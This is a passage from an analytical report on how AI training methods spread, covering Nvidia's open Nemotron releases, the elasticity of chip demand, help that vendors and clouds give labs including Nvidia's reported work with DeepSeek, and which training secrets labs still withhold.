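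Nvidia may want a broader customer base, but this is an inference from Catanzaro's remark that Nvidia has more opportunity when more people build AI. A free framework should matter most to small customers, who usually can't write their own. Nvidia's data-centre sales to buyers other than hyperscalers almost tripled in a year to $47.5 billion, rising from about 31% to 44% of the total. This growth fits the motive but is weak evidence for it, because the category includes specialised cloud companies that may rent their chips to the big labs.

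### From free software to open models

Nvidia has released Megatron-LM since 2019 and Nemotron models since 2023, but its openness about data and recipes is more recent. Catanzaro said the company had been "a little gun-shy" about some of these investments before 2025. That year it began releasing large amounts of pretraining data. Few companies do this, partly because of the legal risk. In December 2025 it released Nemotron 3 Nano with recipes, code and datasets.

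Nvidia has also published Nemotron's post-training methods and the software for training on GPU clusters, according to *英伟达400亿押注开源，边卖铲子边挖矿* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. For a time in June 2026, the largest Nemotron 3 model, Ultra, was the strongest American open-weight model.

Nvidia's recipes contain the kind of knowledge that labs supposedly keep to themselves. Catanzaro said that Nvidia runs many expensive experiments to choose settings and decide how to blend its datasets, and is happy for others to use the results. These results show how to train a good Nemotron model, but they may not be enough to match the leading labs, whose recipes could be better.

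In March 2026 Nvidia formed the Nemotron Coalition with eight other companies, including Mistral, Thinking Machines Lab, Reflection and Cursor. The members share data, expertise and computing power, according to the South Korean report *엔비디아, 첨단 오픈소스 AI 개발사 우회 인수* (권, 2026). This sharing spreads methods among firms that would otherwise have to work them out separately, though it is not the same as publishing them.

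Nvidia has also bought expertise. *Nvidia pays $6bn for Poolside's model factory* (Dina, 2026) describes a letter to investors in Poolside, a start-up that makes coding models. Nvidia agreed to pay $6 billion for a non-exclusive licence to the software Poolside used to build its models, and to offer jobs to 109 Poolside staff. It is also investing $1 billion in the company. 권 reports that the engineers will work on Nemotron.

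The deal supports both sides of the argument about secrecy. If Nvidia publishes what it learns, private know-how will become public, although a licence to use the software does not commit Nvidia to publishing it. But Nvidia paid billions even though it already had Megatron and hundreds of people working on models, which suggests that public software leaves out a lot of what a developer needs. Part of the price was presumably for the staff. Good software also did not solve Poolside's shortage of compute. Its founders told shareholders that in late 2025 they had failed to raise $2 billion within six weeks for a large GPU cluster, and had lost the cluster.

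In September 2026 Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, whose users share more than three million models, for $12.9 billion. Huang wrote in *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (2026) that Nvidia was already the largest contributor of open models and data there, with more than 500 models and 250 datasets. In early December, Nvidia still expected to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026).

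Huang resigned on 12 November 2026, and Nvidia appointed its finance chief, Colette Kress, as interim chief executive. On 1 December Nvidia announced that Nemotron 4 Super, the first model of a new generation, would come out in early 2027. The programme has so far continued since Huang left, though three weeks is a short time to judge by, and work on the model was already well under way when he left.

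Companies do abandon policies of openness. Lambert recalled that Mark Zuckerberg had made an excellent case for Meta's open Llama models and then changed his mind. Nvidia has a stronger reason to continue, because Meta had no chip business that would benefit from other people's use of Llama. If Nvidia stopped publishing, developers would keep the methods it had already published, and only later ones would spread more slowly.

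### Could cheaper training reduce chip sales?

On 27 January 2025, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value. DeepSeek had trained strong models on a fairly small number of chips, and investors feared that the industry would need fewer chips as a result. If they were right, Nvidia hurts its own business by publishing efficient training methods.

The answer depends on the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly use of a product responds to its price. With an elasticity of 2, for example, a 1% fall in price raises use by about 2%. Let n be the elasticity of demand for effective compute, and assume that it is constant. Suppose a new method makes training g times as efficient while the price of an hour on a chip stays the same. A unit of effective compute then costs 1/g of what it did before, and developers use gⁿ times as much. But each chip-hour also supplies g times as much,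 so

chip-hours after ÷ chip-hours before = gⁿ ÷ g = gⁿ⁻¹

Demand for chips rises only if n is greater than 1. The table shows the effect of a threefold gain in efficiency.

| Elasticity (n) | Effective compute used | Chip-hours used |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | × 1 | × 0.33 |
| 0.5 | × 1.7 | × 0.58 |
| 1 | × 3 | × 1 |
| 1.5 | × 5.2 | × 1.7 |
| 2 | × 9 | × 3 |

A developer who repeats the same training run for less money has an elasticity of 0, while one who always spends $10 million and trains a stronger model each time has an elasticity of 1. For total demand to rise, some developers must increase their budgets or new ones must start training. Nvidia's gain from publishing therefore comes partly from the access effect, the spread to new developers that advocates of secrecy want to slow.

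So far, sales have not followed the pattern investors feared. Nvidia's quarterly revenue rose from $57.0 billion to $115.8 billion in the year to October 2026. If efficiency tripled in that time and nothing else affected demand, the elasticity would be about 1.6. But many other things affected demand. For instance, models became more useful, and customers bought many of the chips to run finished models. The true elasticity could therefore be well below 1.6, and even below 1. Nvidia is planning for further growth, and its supply commitments have risen from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer.

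Even with an elasticity below 1, Nvidia could have good reason to publish. If DeepSeek or Google is about to release a similar method, Nvidia cannot prevent the fall in demand by staying silent, but by publishing it can make sure the method runs well on its own chips and perhaps take sales from rivals. This reasoning applies best to methods that others are close to finding. If Nvidia alone discovered a way to train frontier models with a hundredth of the chips, it would need to think much harder about publishing it.

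### Closed libraries and the newest chips

Nvidia keeps some of its software closed. Developers can download cuBLAS and cuDNN, its libraries for matrix multiplication and other basic operations, for free, but Nvidia does not publish most of their source code. This makes it harder for AMD to adapt the code to its own chips. Developers with Nvidia GPUs still benefit from the libraries' speed, so the closed code does little to stop them from training cheaply.

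Nvidia gains most from methods that demonstrate what its newest chips can do, so its choice of which methods to develop matters more to developers on small budgets. Its NVFP4 and MXFP8 recipes are both for Blackwell, while DeepSeek developed the FP8 workaround for the older Hopper chips. Someone who owns old GPUs therefore depends more on work from outside Nvidia.

This limitation is only partial, because a developer who rents chips by the hour can move to newer ones, and Nvidia still improves its software for older hardware. It published tuned settings for DeepSeek-V3 on the H100 four years after announcing that chip. The Tsinghua group that trained a model on gaming GPUs also used Nvidia's free software.

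鲍, citing Reuters, writes that US Justice Department antitrust officials are asking whether Nvidia offers more chips to customers who also buy its networking equipment and its Groq processors, which run finished models quickly. Stan (2026) writes in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* that officials also want to know whether buying Hugging Face would let Nvidia control a key distribution point for AI. An inquiry is not evidence of wrongdoing, and Huang promised that Hugging Face would continue to support other companies' chips. If Nvidia broke that promise, training methods for rival hardware would become harder to find, but methods for its own GPUs might spread faster.

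### Methods that do not sell chips

Nvidia publishes algorithmic methods, such as LatentMoE, as well as systems methods. Some reduce the number of operations a task needs. Attention compares each token with the tokens before it, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation for attention. Nemotron 3 combines attention with a state-space model, which instead carries forward a fixed-size summary of the text. Huang told Stratechery that this hybrid design made Nemotron 3 intelligent and efficient.

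Catanzaro explained that many developers depend on a model for income, whereas Nvidia depends on selling systems. If a dataset or technique leads more people to work on AI, Nvidia can benefit even when the technique isn't specific to its hardware. But the benefit is indirect, and smallest for methods that work just as well on a rival's chips or let customers delay buying new ones. UCCL-EP, which works across Nvidia and AMD chips, came from a community project rather than from Nvidia.

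Nvidia also has reasons to protect the labs' secrets. It works closely with many AI companies, whose engineers would stop confiding in it if it published what they told it. According to 鲍, it has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, which are among the biggest users of its chips. Publishing a method that wiped out their lead could lower the value of those investments and the amount the two labs can spend on GPUs.

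| Kind of method | Nvidia's incentive to publish | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Recipes for new chip features | very strong | NVFP4 training |
| Parallelism and communication on its systems | strong | HybridEP |
| General algorithmic methods and data | moderate, through growth in the number of developers | LatentMoE, Nemotron datasets |
| Methods that favour rival or older chips | weak | training across Nvidia and AMD chips |
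| Methods that customers reveal in confidence | negative | labs' private recipes |

Nvidia's incentive to publish is thus strongest for systems methods, and it also covers any algorithmic methods that its researchers find or learn from other people's publications. How soon Nvidia publishes the labs' private algorithmic methods depends on how far its researchers are behind the labs. According to the report that Reuters relayed in August 2026, the goal for Nemotron 4 was to challenge the best open models, which trail the leading closed ones.

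## Help that clouds and chip vendors give to particular customers

Anyone who can read a paper or download a framework can try a published method, but clouds and chip vendors also help selected customers individually by lending engineers, tuning code or giving away computing time. This help can pass on skills that aren't in any paper. It can also bring a supplier's staff into labs that keep their methods secret, where the staff may learn things that other customers would like to know.

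### The skill that papers leave out

Tacit knowledge is skill that people pick up through practice and find hard to write down. In large training runs, much of it concerns debugging and tuning. When a run slows down or its loss jumps, an experienced engineer can often guess whether the cause is a faulty network card, a bad layout or an overloaded expert. Papers usually give the settings that worked on one cluster but seldom explain how the team recognised the ones that didn't.

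The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* is more detailed than most, but it still leaves readers a lot to work out. DeepSeek's engineers reserved 20 of each chip's processor blocks for communication so that the chips could exchange data while calculating. Otherwise, the chips would have spent about as long on one as on the other. The engineers adjusted the balance between communication and calculation by hand, and a developer with a different network can copy the idea but has to find a new balance.

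DeepSeek's engineers also published a failed experiment, in which they gave activation gradients one scale for each 128 × 128 block, as they did for parameters, and a 16-billion-parameter test model diverged. Other developers can now avoid that mistake. If DeepSeek had not published this result, only its own staff and any supplier's engineer who was helping them would have known about it.

Even the largest companies value this skill. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the FTC, the US competition regulator, draws on confidential documents from Microsoft, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic. One of the five wrote that only a few groups in the world understood how to train a large language model. A cloud company wrote that a partnership with a lab would help it learn the "art" of refining such models more quickly. The documents run only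 to September 2024, and the FTC removed most details that would show which company wrote what.

### Why large customers get more help

A free framework costs its maker almost nothing for each extra user, but an engineer can help only a few customers at a time. Suppose a small team of engineers costs $500,000 for one job and raises a customer's chip utilisation from 30% to 40%. The customer can then do the same training in three-quarters of the chip-hours, which would save $25 million on a $100 million bill. On a $2 million bill, the saving would only match the team's cost. A university group with a $100,000 bill would save $25,000, a twentieth of the team's cost.

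These invented numbers leave out what the supplier learns and the loyalty it wins, but they show why suppliers mostly send engineers to customers with many chips. In an April 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Jensen Huang said that Nvidia places engineers inside AI labs and that they routinely make the labs' existing systems two to three times as fast, according to Raydata's *Jensen Huang — “Will Nvidia’s moat persist?”* (2026). Huang was explaining why customers stay with Nvidia, so his claim is partly a sales pitch, and the summary does not separate training from running finished models. If the claim is even roughly right, labs with public software and good engineers still run their systems well below the speed they could reach.

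The labs get similar help from their cloud partners. FTC staff found that OpenAI and Anthropic had access to their partners' engineers, and that lab and cloud staff met regularly to fix problems that were slowing the labs down. An ordinary customer might have to pay extra for that level of service.

Small customers may not get the chips at all. In 2023, one of the three big clouds wrote that it could not serve a growing number of start-ups that needed short bursts of GPU time and couldn't commit to long contracts. According to another document, a few large customers with steep discounts were using a disproportionate share of scarce GPUs. Supply has grown since then, so these complaints may be out of date.

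### Clouds that run or back a closed lab

Microsoft, Google and Amazon all sell computing power to outsiders, and each owns part or all of a lab that keeps its methods secret. The last column of the table is an inference from their interests.

| Cloud | Training software it offers | Closed lab it runs or backs | What it has most reason to withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | DeepSpeed, at the PyTorch Foundation since 2025 | OpenAI | OpenAI's research methods |
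| Google | JAX and MaxText | Google DeepMind, Anthropic | how it trains Gemini |
| Amazon | Neuron and recipes for its Trainium chips | Anthropic | how Anthropic uses Trainium, and plans for later chips |

A company can back a secretive lab and still publish its own work. Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider in 2019, and over the next few years its researchers released ZeRO, DeepSpeed and Tutel, which helped other developers train models that competed with OpenAI's. Microsoft could gain from this too, because developers who used DeepSpeed might well rent their GPUs from Microsoft.

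Microsoft obtained OpenAI's own methods under contract. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in 2023 that if OpenAI disappeared, Microsoft would have "all of the rights to continue the innovation". When the two companies revised their deal in October 2025, OpenAI announced that Microsoft would keep its rights to "the confidential methods used in the development of models and systems" until 2030 or until an expert panel confirmed that OpenAI had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), whichever came first.

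The time limit did not apply to Microsoft's rights to model architectures and weights, according to The Decoder. Microsoft also gained the right to pursue AGI alone or with other partners, with compute limits on any such models that used OpenAI's technology before the panel had ruled. In an April 2026 history of the AGI clause, the programmer Simon Willison noted that the companies had earlier tied AGI to about $100 billion in profits. The clause has since gone, so these terms describe Microsoft's access in late 2025, which may have changed.

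Microsoft therefore had lawful access to some of the secret methods that matter most to the argument about lab secrecy. But by late 2024 it had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, and publishing those methods would have helped OpenAI's rivals. Microsoft also built a supercomputer exclusively for OpenAI, and it could use that experience to help other customers without revealing how OpenAI trained its models.

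Google is in a more awkward position, because it develops its own frontier models, rents TPUs to competitors and had invested $2.55 billion in Anthropic by the time of the FTC study. It has to teach outsiders to use TPUs in order to sell them, and it does so through JAX and MaxText. Selling TPUs gives it no reason to explain what data goes into Gemini or how its researchers choose their settings. An outside developer who follows Google's public examples can therefore learn to run a TPU efficiently but still know little about how to train a model as good as Gemini.

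Amazon depends even more on instructions. Developers have had nearly two decades to get used to CUDA, but far fewer have worked with Amazon's Trainium chips, which they program with its Neuron software. A ready-made recipe spares them much of the learning. Since Neuron works only with Amazon's chips, the recipes also give developers a reason to stay with Amazon.

Anthropic has said publicly that it works closely with Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip-design company, on future versions of the Trainium chip. Microsoft likewise asked OpenAI to refine and test its Maia chip. One participant in the FTC study estimated that such joint work had lowered the cloud companies' cost for a given level of performance. If Amazon designs a circuit to suit Anthropic's models, any customer who later rents that chip can use the circuit too but doesn't learn why Anthropic wanted it.

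Cloud providers also value a lab's plans because they help predict demand. One provider described its partnership as a "multi-year crystal ball" for future AI infrastructure needs. Another saw its partner as a "bridge" until the provider's own models could compete. A provider trying to build competitive models wants to learn a lab's methods but has little reason to pass them on.

### CoreWeave's free GPUs

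A new cloud company without a frontier lab has more reason to help a small developer. CoreWeave was just starting its cloud business when it gave the volunteers at EleutherAI free GPUs to develop and train GPT-NeoX-20B. It wanted to have the hardware tested and to find out what customers would need to train large language models on it.

EleutherAI's members paid nothing for the project's compute. They had previously used free TPUs from a Google research programme, which let Google test and advertise its chips, but these were not enough to train a model of GPT-3's size. CoreWeave benefited too, because the volunteers found faults while training on its machines and taught the company what a large run requires. A paying customer might have been less patient with this process.

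Donated compute addresses the lack of access to hardware, which free software can't fix. But this help is limited, because a supplier no longer needs volunteers once it has tested its hardware and found enough paying customers.

Other suppliers offer more modest help. Nebius worked with TorchTitan's developers on a recipe for its customers, and it can spread the cost of the tuning over everyone who rents a similar cluster. Governments can also donate computing time, as French research agencies did when they gave BigScience about €3 million worth on a public supercomputer to train BLOOM.

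A donor or a consulting engineer knows who the customer is, whereas Nvidia cannot know who downloads Megatron-LM. A supplier can therefore refuse to help someone it distrusts, so a criminal group would find it much harder to get an engineer's time than a copy of the code. This safeguard works only if the supplier can tell which customers are dangerous.

### Nvidia's work with DeepSeek

On 28 January 2026 John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House Select Committee on China, wrote to the US commerce secretary about help that Nvidia had given DeepSeek (House Select Committee on China, 2026). His letter draws on records the committee obtained from Nvidia. The records cover Nvidia's activities in 2024, according to a Reuters report in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. DeepSeek published V3 in December of that year.

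Moolenaar wrote that Nvidia's "technology development personnel" had helped DeepSeek make training much more efficient through an "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware". He added that Nvidia had boasted in an internal report that V3 needed only 2.788 million GPU-hours on the H800, less than US developers typically use for models of that class. In his view, this help had undermined American export controls because DeepSeek got near-frontier performance from a chip that the US government had restricted.

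Nvidia had told the committee that it worked with DeepSeek "to promote the [AI] ecosystem flywheel and improve NVIDIA's products". The flywheel is a cycle in which successful models on Nvidia's chips attract developers, who write more software for the chips, which attracts more buyers. The records partly support the claim about improving products. Nvidia proposed selling DeepSeek's technology to businesses in a ready-to-run package, and its engineers used DeepSeek's R1 model to write GPU code for attention automatically.

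Moolenaar acknowledged that DeepSeek was on no US blacklist, that nothing in public pointed to military work, and that Nvidia had treated it as a partner "deserving of standard technical support". He did not claim that Nvidia knew it was helping a military supplier. Reports that Chinese military hospitals and mobilisation offices were using DeepSeek's models appeared only later. Reuters noted that Nvidia had designed the H800 for the Chinese market and sold it there before export controls covered it in 2023.

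Nvidia replied publicly that China had more than enough domestic chips for its armed forces, and that it would make no sense for them to depend on American technology. It added that the administration's critics were "unintentionally promoting the interests of foreign competitors". 3DTested's *Nvidia says Chinese military dependence on American tech would be nonsensical*, which quotes this remark, points out that Nvidia did not directly address the allegation of technical help. DeepSeek did not respond to Reuters.

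The GPU-hours in the letter match DeepSeek's own paper, which breaks them down as follows. The costs assume a rent of $2 an hour.

| Stage | Thousand H800 hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664 | $5.328 million |
| Training on longer texts | 119 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788 | $5.576 million |

DeepSeek's total leaves out its earlier research and test runs, so it understates the cost of developing the model. Simple arithmetic makes the figure for the final run look plausible, though *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) notes that some people have doubted it. Pretraining took 3.7 × 10²⁴ operations, at about 250 billion per token. Spread over 2.664 million chip-hours, that is about 386 trillion operations a second for each chip. Nvidia's engineers later reached 368 trillion with the same model design on H100s, using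 software that anyone can download.

An Nvidia employee may have copied DeepSeek's description of its own work into an internal report, which would explain the match whether or not the description is accurate. Both phrases that Moolenaar quoted from Nvidia's records appear word for word in DeepSeek's paper. The sentence about GPU-hours is in the abstract, and the introduction credits the low cost to DeepSeek's "optimized co-design of algorithms, frameworks, and hardware".

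Some of the coverage left out that possibility. Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026) put the phrase in its headline and attributed it to Nvidia. Moolenaar did not give the date of the internal report. If Nvidia wrote it before DeepSeek's paper came out, the shared wording would suggest much closer cooperation.

DeepSeek's paper gives little evidence that Nvidia contributed much. It describes the training framework as the work of DeepSeek's own engineers "from the ground up" and lists only DeepSeek staff as contributors. It also criticises the default way of adding up numbers in Nvidia's FP8 software, which DeepSeek had to work around. Nvidia could still have given important help, because companies often leave a supplier's support out of their papers, and DeepSeek had political reasons to stress its independence.

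Moolenaar did not say what Nvidia's engineers did, how long they worked or how many GPU-hours they saved. For a rough upper bound, suppose they tripled DeepSeek's training speed, the top of the range that Huang described. Without their help, V3 would have needed about 8.4 million GPU-hours instead of 2.8 million. On DeepSeek's 2,048 chips, training would have taken 170 days instead of 57.

Meta needed 30.84 million H100 hours to train Llama 3.1 405B. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* reports that it performed no better than V3. Even the slower version of V3 would have used little more than a quarter of those hours. Llama performs about ten times as many operations per token as V3, and both models trained on roughly 15 trillion tokens. DeepSeek's mixture of experts therefore accounts for nearly all of the elevenfold difference between Llama's hours and those V3 actually used, provided that DeepSeek's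 software kept the chips busy.

Nvidia's engineers might have helped DeepSeek with that last condition, which is hard to meet. Traffic between chips would have taken about as long as the calculations, so failing to overlap the two could have nearly doubled the training time. The engineers' help would have been worth several million dollars at most, less than many start-ups spend on chips, but it could also have saved DeepSeek months.

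The dispute has continued. The House Select Committee on China interviewed Huang on 1 December 2026, and its *Moolenaar* (2026) quotes the chairman as calling Huang "very naive" about the challenge from China. Neither side has yet published records that would settle how much Nvidia contributed, such as an engineer's measurements of V3's training speed before and after a change.

### Whether suppliers carry ideas between labs

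An engineer who has spent months speeding up one lab's training run still knows the methods when helping the next customer. Nvidia works with most of the leading labs, and Google and Amazon both serve Anthropic while building their own models. If these companies' engineers passed on what they learned, a lab could lose its secrets without publishing anything.

There is good evidence that methods pass from a lab to its own cloud partner. FTC staff found that at least one partnership let employees spend most of their time working inside the other company. One of the companies called such employees "the primary vehicle" for transferring information about technology and intellectual property. A cloud company listed "pretraining algorithmic insights" as something it might share with its partner, and another planned to train its own models on a lab's outputs.

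The labs had agreed to much of this in return for money and computing power, but tension remained. One document described the risk that cloud partners would end up "cloning" the labs' research, and one cloud provider noted that its partner saw the provider as a competitive threat. Both remarks appear in the staff report's section on the partnerships' possible effects. Melissa Holyoak, an FTC commissioner, dissented from that section, though she agreed with part of the report. Her objection is a reason for caution about the harms that FTC staff suggested, but the remarks themselves come from the companies.

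No public evidence shows that an engineer from Nvidia or a cloud company has passed one lab's secret method to another. There is also little evidence about what would stop this. The FTC did not publish the partnerships' contracts, and the public knows almost nothing about the confidentiality terms for Nvidia engineers who work inside labs. Some suppliers may keep separate teams for rival customers, but outsiders cannot check this without the contracts.

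Nvidia runs expensive experiments to rediscover what its customers keep secret. It would have little need to do so if its engineers could freely share what they saw at those customers, which suggests that the barriers protect at least some valuable findings.

Less specific knowledge can spread without anyone breaking a promise. For example, an Nvidia engineer might find that a lab's run is slow because a library handles matrices of a certain shape badly. Nvidia fixes the library, and every customer gets the faster version in the next release. The lab loses a small advantage in speed, but its rivals don't learn which model it was training or why it needed that shape. Systems methods can leak this way much more easily than a choice of data or a new training objective, because a supplier has no need to build those into its products.

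People also take tacit knowledge with them when they change jobs. A lab can forbid former employees to copy its files, but it can't stop them from recognising problems they have seen before. In 2024 the heads of three AI start-ups, Inflection, Character.AI and Adept, moved to senior posts at Microsoft, Google and Amazon respectively as part of deals between the companies.

All these routes mainly help companies that already have a lot of compute. Small developers could benefit from the methods a cloud learns from a lab only if the cloud published them or built them into a product, and its investment in the lab gives it a reason not to. Help given to an open developer can spread further. Whatever Nvidia taught DeepSeek in 2024, DeepSeek was free to describe the resulting software in its papers and release the code. It had begun to do both within two months of announcing V3.

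## What labs still keep secret and how much delay it buys

DeepSeek published a great deal about how it trained V3, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish much less about their current models. How long this secrecy delays other developers depends on how much of the recent progress the labs withhold and how quickly outsiders rediscover it.

### What packaged tools leave out

A free framework can make a model train quickly, but it doesn't include most of the choices that determine what the model learns, so the model may still learn nothing useful.

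| What the package lacks | Kind of method | Public substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| Data mixtures: which texts to use, how to filter them and in what proportions | algorithmic | Nvidia's Nemotron datasets, other open collections |
| Reinforcement learning environments: tasks with an automatic way to score a model's attempts | algorithmic | Nemotron's post-training methods |
| New architectures and optimizers | algorithmic | DeepSeek's designs, LatentMoE |
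| Settings found in costly experiments | algorithmic for learning rates, systems for chip layouts | settings from Nvidia and DeepSeek |
| Knowledge of what failed | both | a few reported failures, such as DeepSeek's diverged test model |

Data may be the most valuable thing labs keep secret. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models on combinations of public recipes and public datasets from 2019 to 2025. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, while better architectures, optimizers and settings cut it by a factor of 3.7. Anyone can use these datasets, so a lab gains an advantage only from what it has beyond them. Patel and Han also warn that careful filtering may matter less for large models, and that the main benefit of new model designs was to make very large runs possible.

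Labs hide their reinforcement learning methods as well as their pretraining data. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but GPT-4o scored 127 on a measure of capability and o3 scored 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. A developer who copied GPT-4o's pretraining perfectly would still have had to work out the tasks, scoring and settings that turned such a model into o3.

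Failed experiments are expensive to repeat. Suppose a lab tests 20 changes at $1 million each and keeps two of them. A rival who knows which two worked can confirm them for $2 million, while one who knows only that some improvement exists may have to spend the whole $20 million. Labs spend more of their compute on experiments than on anything else, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), so knowing which changes worked could save a small developer a lot of money.

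Labs think they have something to protect. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the evaluation group METR, examined how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential material before publication. According to the assessment, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and described its aim as "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". The removed material may include measurements of progress as well as methods, so its removal doesn't show how much time a rival could save by reading it.

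### What 809 models show about developers' advantages

Mertens and colleagues tried to measure the advantage statistically. They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with each model's training compute and its score on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge. They then fitted this equation, in which y is the share of questions a model answers correctly, adjusted for guessing:

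ln(y ÷ (1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period effect + company effect + remainder

The left side uses a logarithm because scores level off as they approach 100%. With ten times the compute, a model that scored 50% would score about 69%. The period effect measures progress that all developers share, and the company effect measures how much better or worse a company's models do than those of small developers with the same compute at the same time. The remainder is specific to each model.

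An effect of x is equivalent to multiplying compute by 10^(x ÷ 0.79). The effect for the last period is 0.69, so shared progress between the first part of the sample and the last was worth about 7.5 times as much compute. The company effects vary far more.

| Company | Efficiency compared with small developers | Clearly different from 1? |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 61 | yes |
| Microsoft | 60 | yes |
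| OpenAI | 10 | no |
| Anthropic | 9 | no |
| Google | 6 | yes |
| Meta | 5 | weakly |
| DeepSeek | 2 | no |

These differences mattered little at the frontier. The best model in the first period was Meta's Llama 2 70B, and the best in the last was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which used about 5,000 times as much compute. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of frontier performance to compute, and calculate that the extra compute alone could account for the whole improvement between the two models. This suggests that a lab with clever methods but few chips would struggle to overtake OpenAI.

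An actor with little compute who only wants to reach a level others have already passed is in a different position. Mertens and colleagues also looked for the smallest model from a major developer that could score at least 15%. The compute required fell 50-fold during the period, from Google's Flan-UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B. On the equation's scale, shared progress contributed 0.7 to the score and company effects contributed 0.8, so the two mattered about equally.

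### Why a company effect is not a secret

Mertens and colleagues define a developer's "secret sauce" broadly enough to include good datasets, skilled engineers and larger "teacher" models, none of which has to be a secret method. Their findings therefore don't establish that companies withhold about half of the progress that matters to small developers.

Nvidia and Microsoft, which released Megatron-LM and DeepSpeed, have the largest estimated effects on efficiency. The estimates for OpenAI and Anthropic, which are much more secretive, are not reliably distinguishable from zero. The study's standard error implies a 95% range for OpenAI's efficiency of roughly one-fifth to 550 times that of a small developer. Secretive labs also publish little data to analyze, and for large private models the study had to rely on outside guesses about size and training data.

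Distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger model's outputs, inflates some of the effects. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a larger model and training the remainder to imitate the original. The study lists 10²¹·⁴ FLOP for Minitron, enough to train a 4-billion-parameter model on only about 100 billion tokens, so the figure cannot include the compute used to train the larger model. Part of the 50-fold saving therefore comes from compute Nvidia had already used, and a developer without a teacher model couldn't repeat it, even with full knowledge of the method.

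The study's method of counting compute can also hide efficiency. Its figure for DeepSeek-V3 is 10²⁵·⁸ FLOP, about 17 times the 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP that pretraining took. The figure matches a calculation that uses all of the model's parameters instead of the 37 billion that process each token. If the study used that calculation, it counted the compute that DeepSeek saved with its mixture of experts as compute used, and its efficiency estimate of about 2 for DeepSeek is too low.

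Companies can also tune their models to a test. When Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis on competition mathematics, the spread between models from the same company grew from 41-fold to 186-fold, and they suggest that some developers had targeted mathematics. A company that chose its data to resemble the test would look efficient even if its method didn't help much on other tasks.

If OpenAI and Google both discover a method and neither publishes it, the gain can look like shared progress in the study instead of a company effect. The study also leaves out reasoning models such as o1, because it lacked data on the compute they use while answering, though reasoning was probably the most valuable secret of the period. The study is therefore good evidence that developers differ in efficiency, but its even split between shared and company gains is only a rough guide to how much of the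 progress came from secret methods.

### How much the labs know that others don't

Buck and Anders, in *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, doubt that the labs have many valuable secrets. Buck works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, and talks regularly to lab employees. His median guess is that working at a frontier lab would provide about as much useful information as knowing now what outsiders will know in 2.5 months. Lab employees he asked gave similar estimates.

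This estimate is about what is useful for making AI safe, which may differ from what is useful for training a model cheaply. Buck thinks most architectural changes since the first GPT have made no difference to safety, though some saved a lot of compute. Buck also hears rumours that would not reach a small developer in another country.

The essay's evidence about algorithms applies more directly. Open-weight models are not far behind closed ones, even though their developers have less compute and worse data. If the labs had large algorithmic secrets as well, the gap ought to be wider. But Buck and Anders add that open-weight developers probably relied heavily on distillation, which could make their models perform nearly as well as the labs' even if their own methods were much further behind.

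Epoch AI examined how a developer with a tenth of a frontier lab's compute might make up the difference. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. A developer with less compute could invent better methods than the frontier labs, copy their methods, or train on their models' outputs.

Smaller companies are unlikely to invent better methods than the labs, which can afford more experiments and pay researchers more. They do copy the labs, but the labs also read their papers and hire their staff. MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute on experiments than on their final training runs, which suggests that even with copying they have to work out a good deal for themselves.

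Distillation helps small developers more than large ones. About 4 billion tokens are enough to transfer much of DeepSeek R1's reasoning ability to another model. MiniMax may have obtained around 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude. The essay's guess is that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap several-fold but doesn't close it.

A developer can shrink a model only so far this way. The table shows scores for R1 and four Qwen models trained on its outputs.

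| Model | Parameters used per token | AIME, competition mathematics | GPQA, graduate-level science |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Distilled, largest | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Distilled | 14 billion | 69.7% | 59.1% |
| Distilled | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Distilled, smallest | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, weakens the case for secrecy about methods. Even if a lab hides every detail of how it trained a model, anyone who can buy enough of the model's answers can get some of the benefit. To prevent this, the lab would have to restrict access to the model and lose customers.

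### OpenAI's falling loss

On 22 November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) gave outsiders an unusual look at how fast OpenAI had been improving. It reported the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, measured on text from the company's own codebase. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that this would give competitors a clearer picture of the company's position.

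The measure is loss, also called log-perplexity (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). As the model reads a text, it assigns a probability to each token that actually comes next, and the loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities. If a model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.5 and 0.25, the loss is (0.69 + 1.39) ÷ 2 = 1.04.

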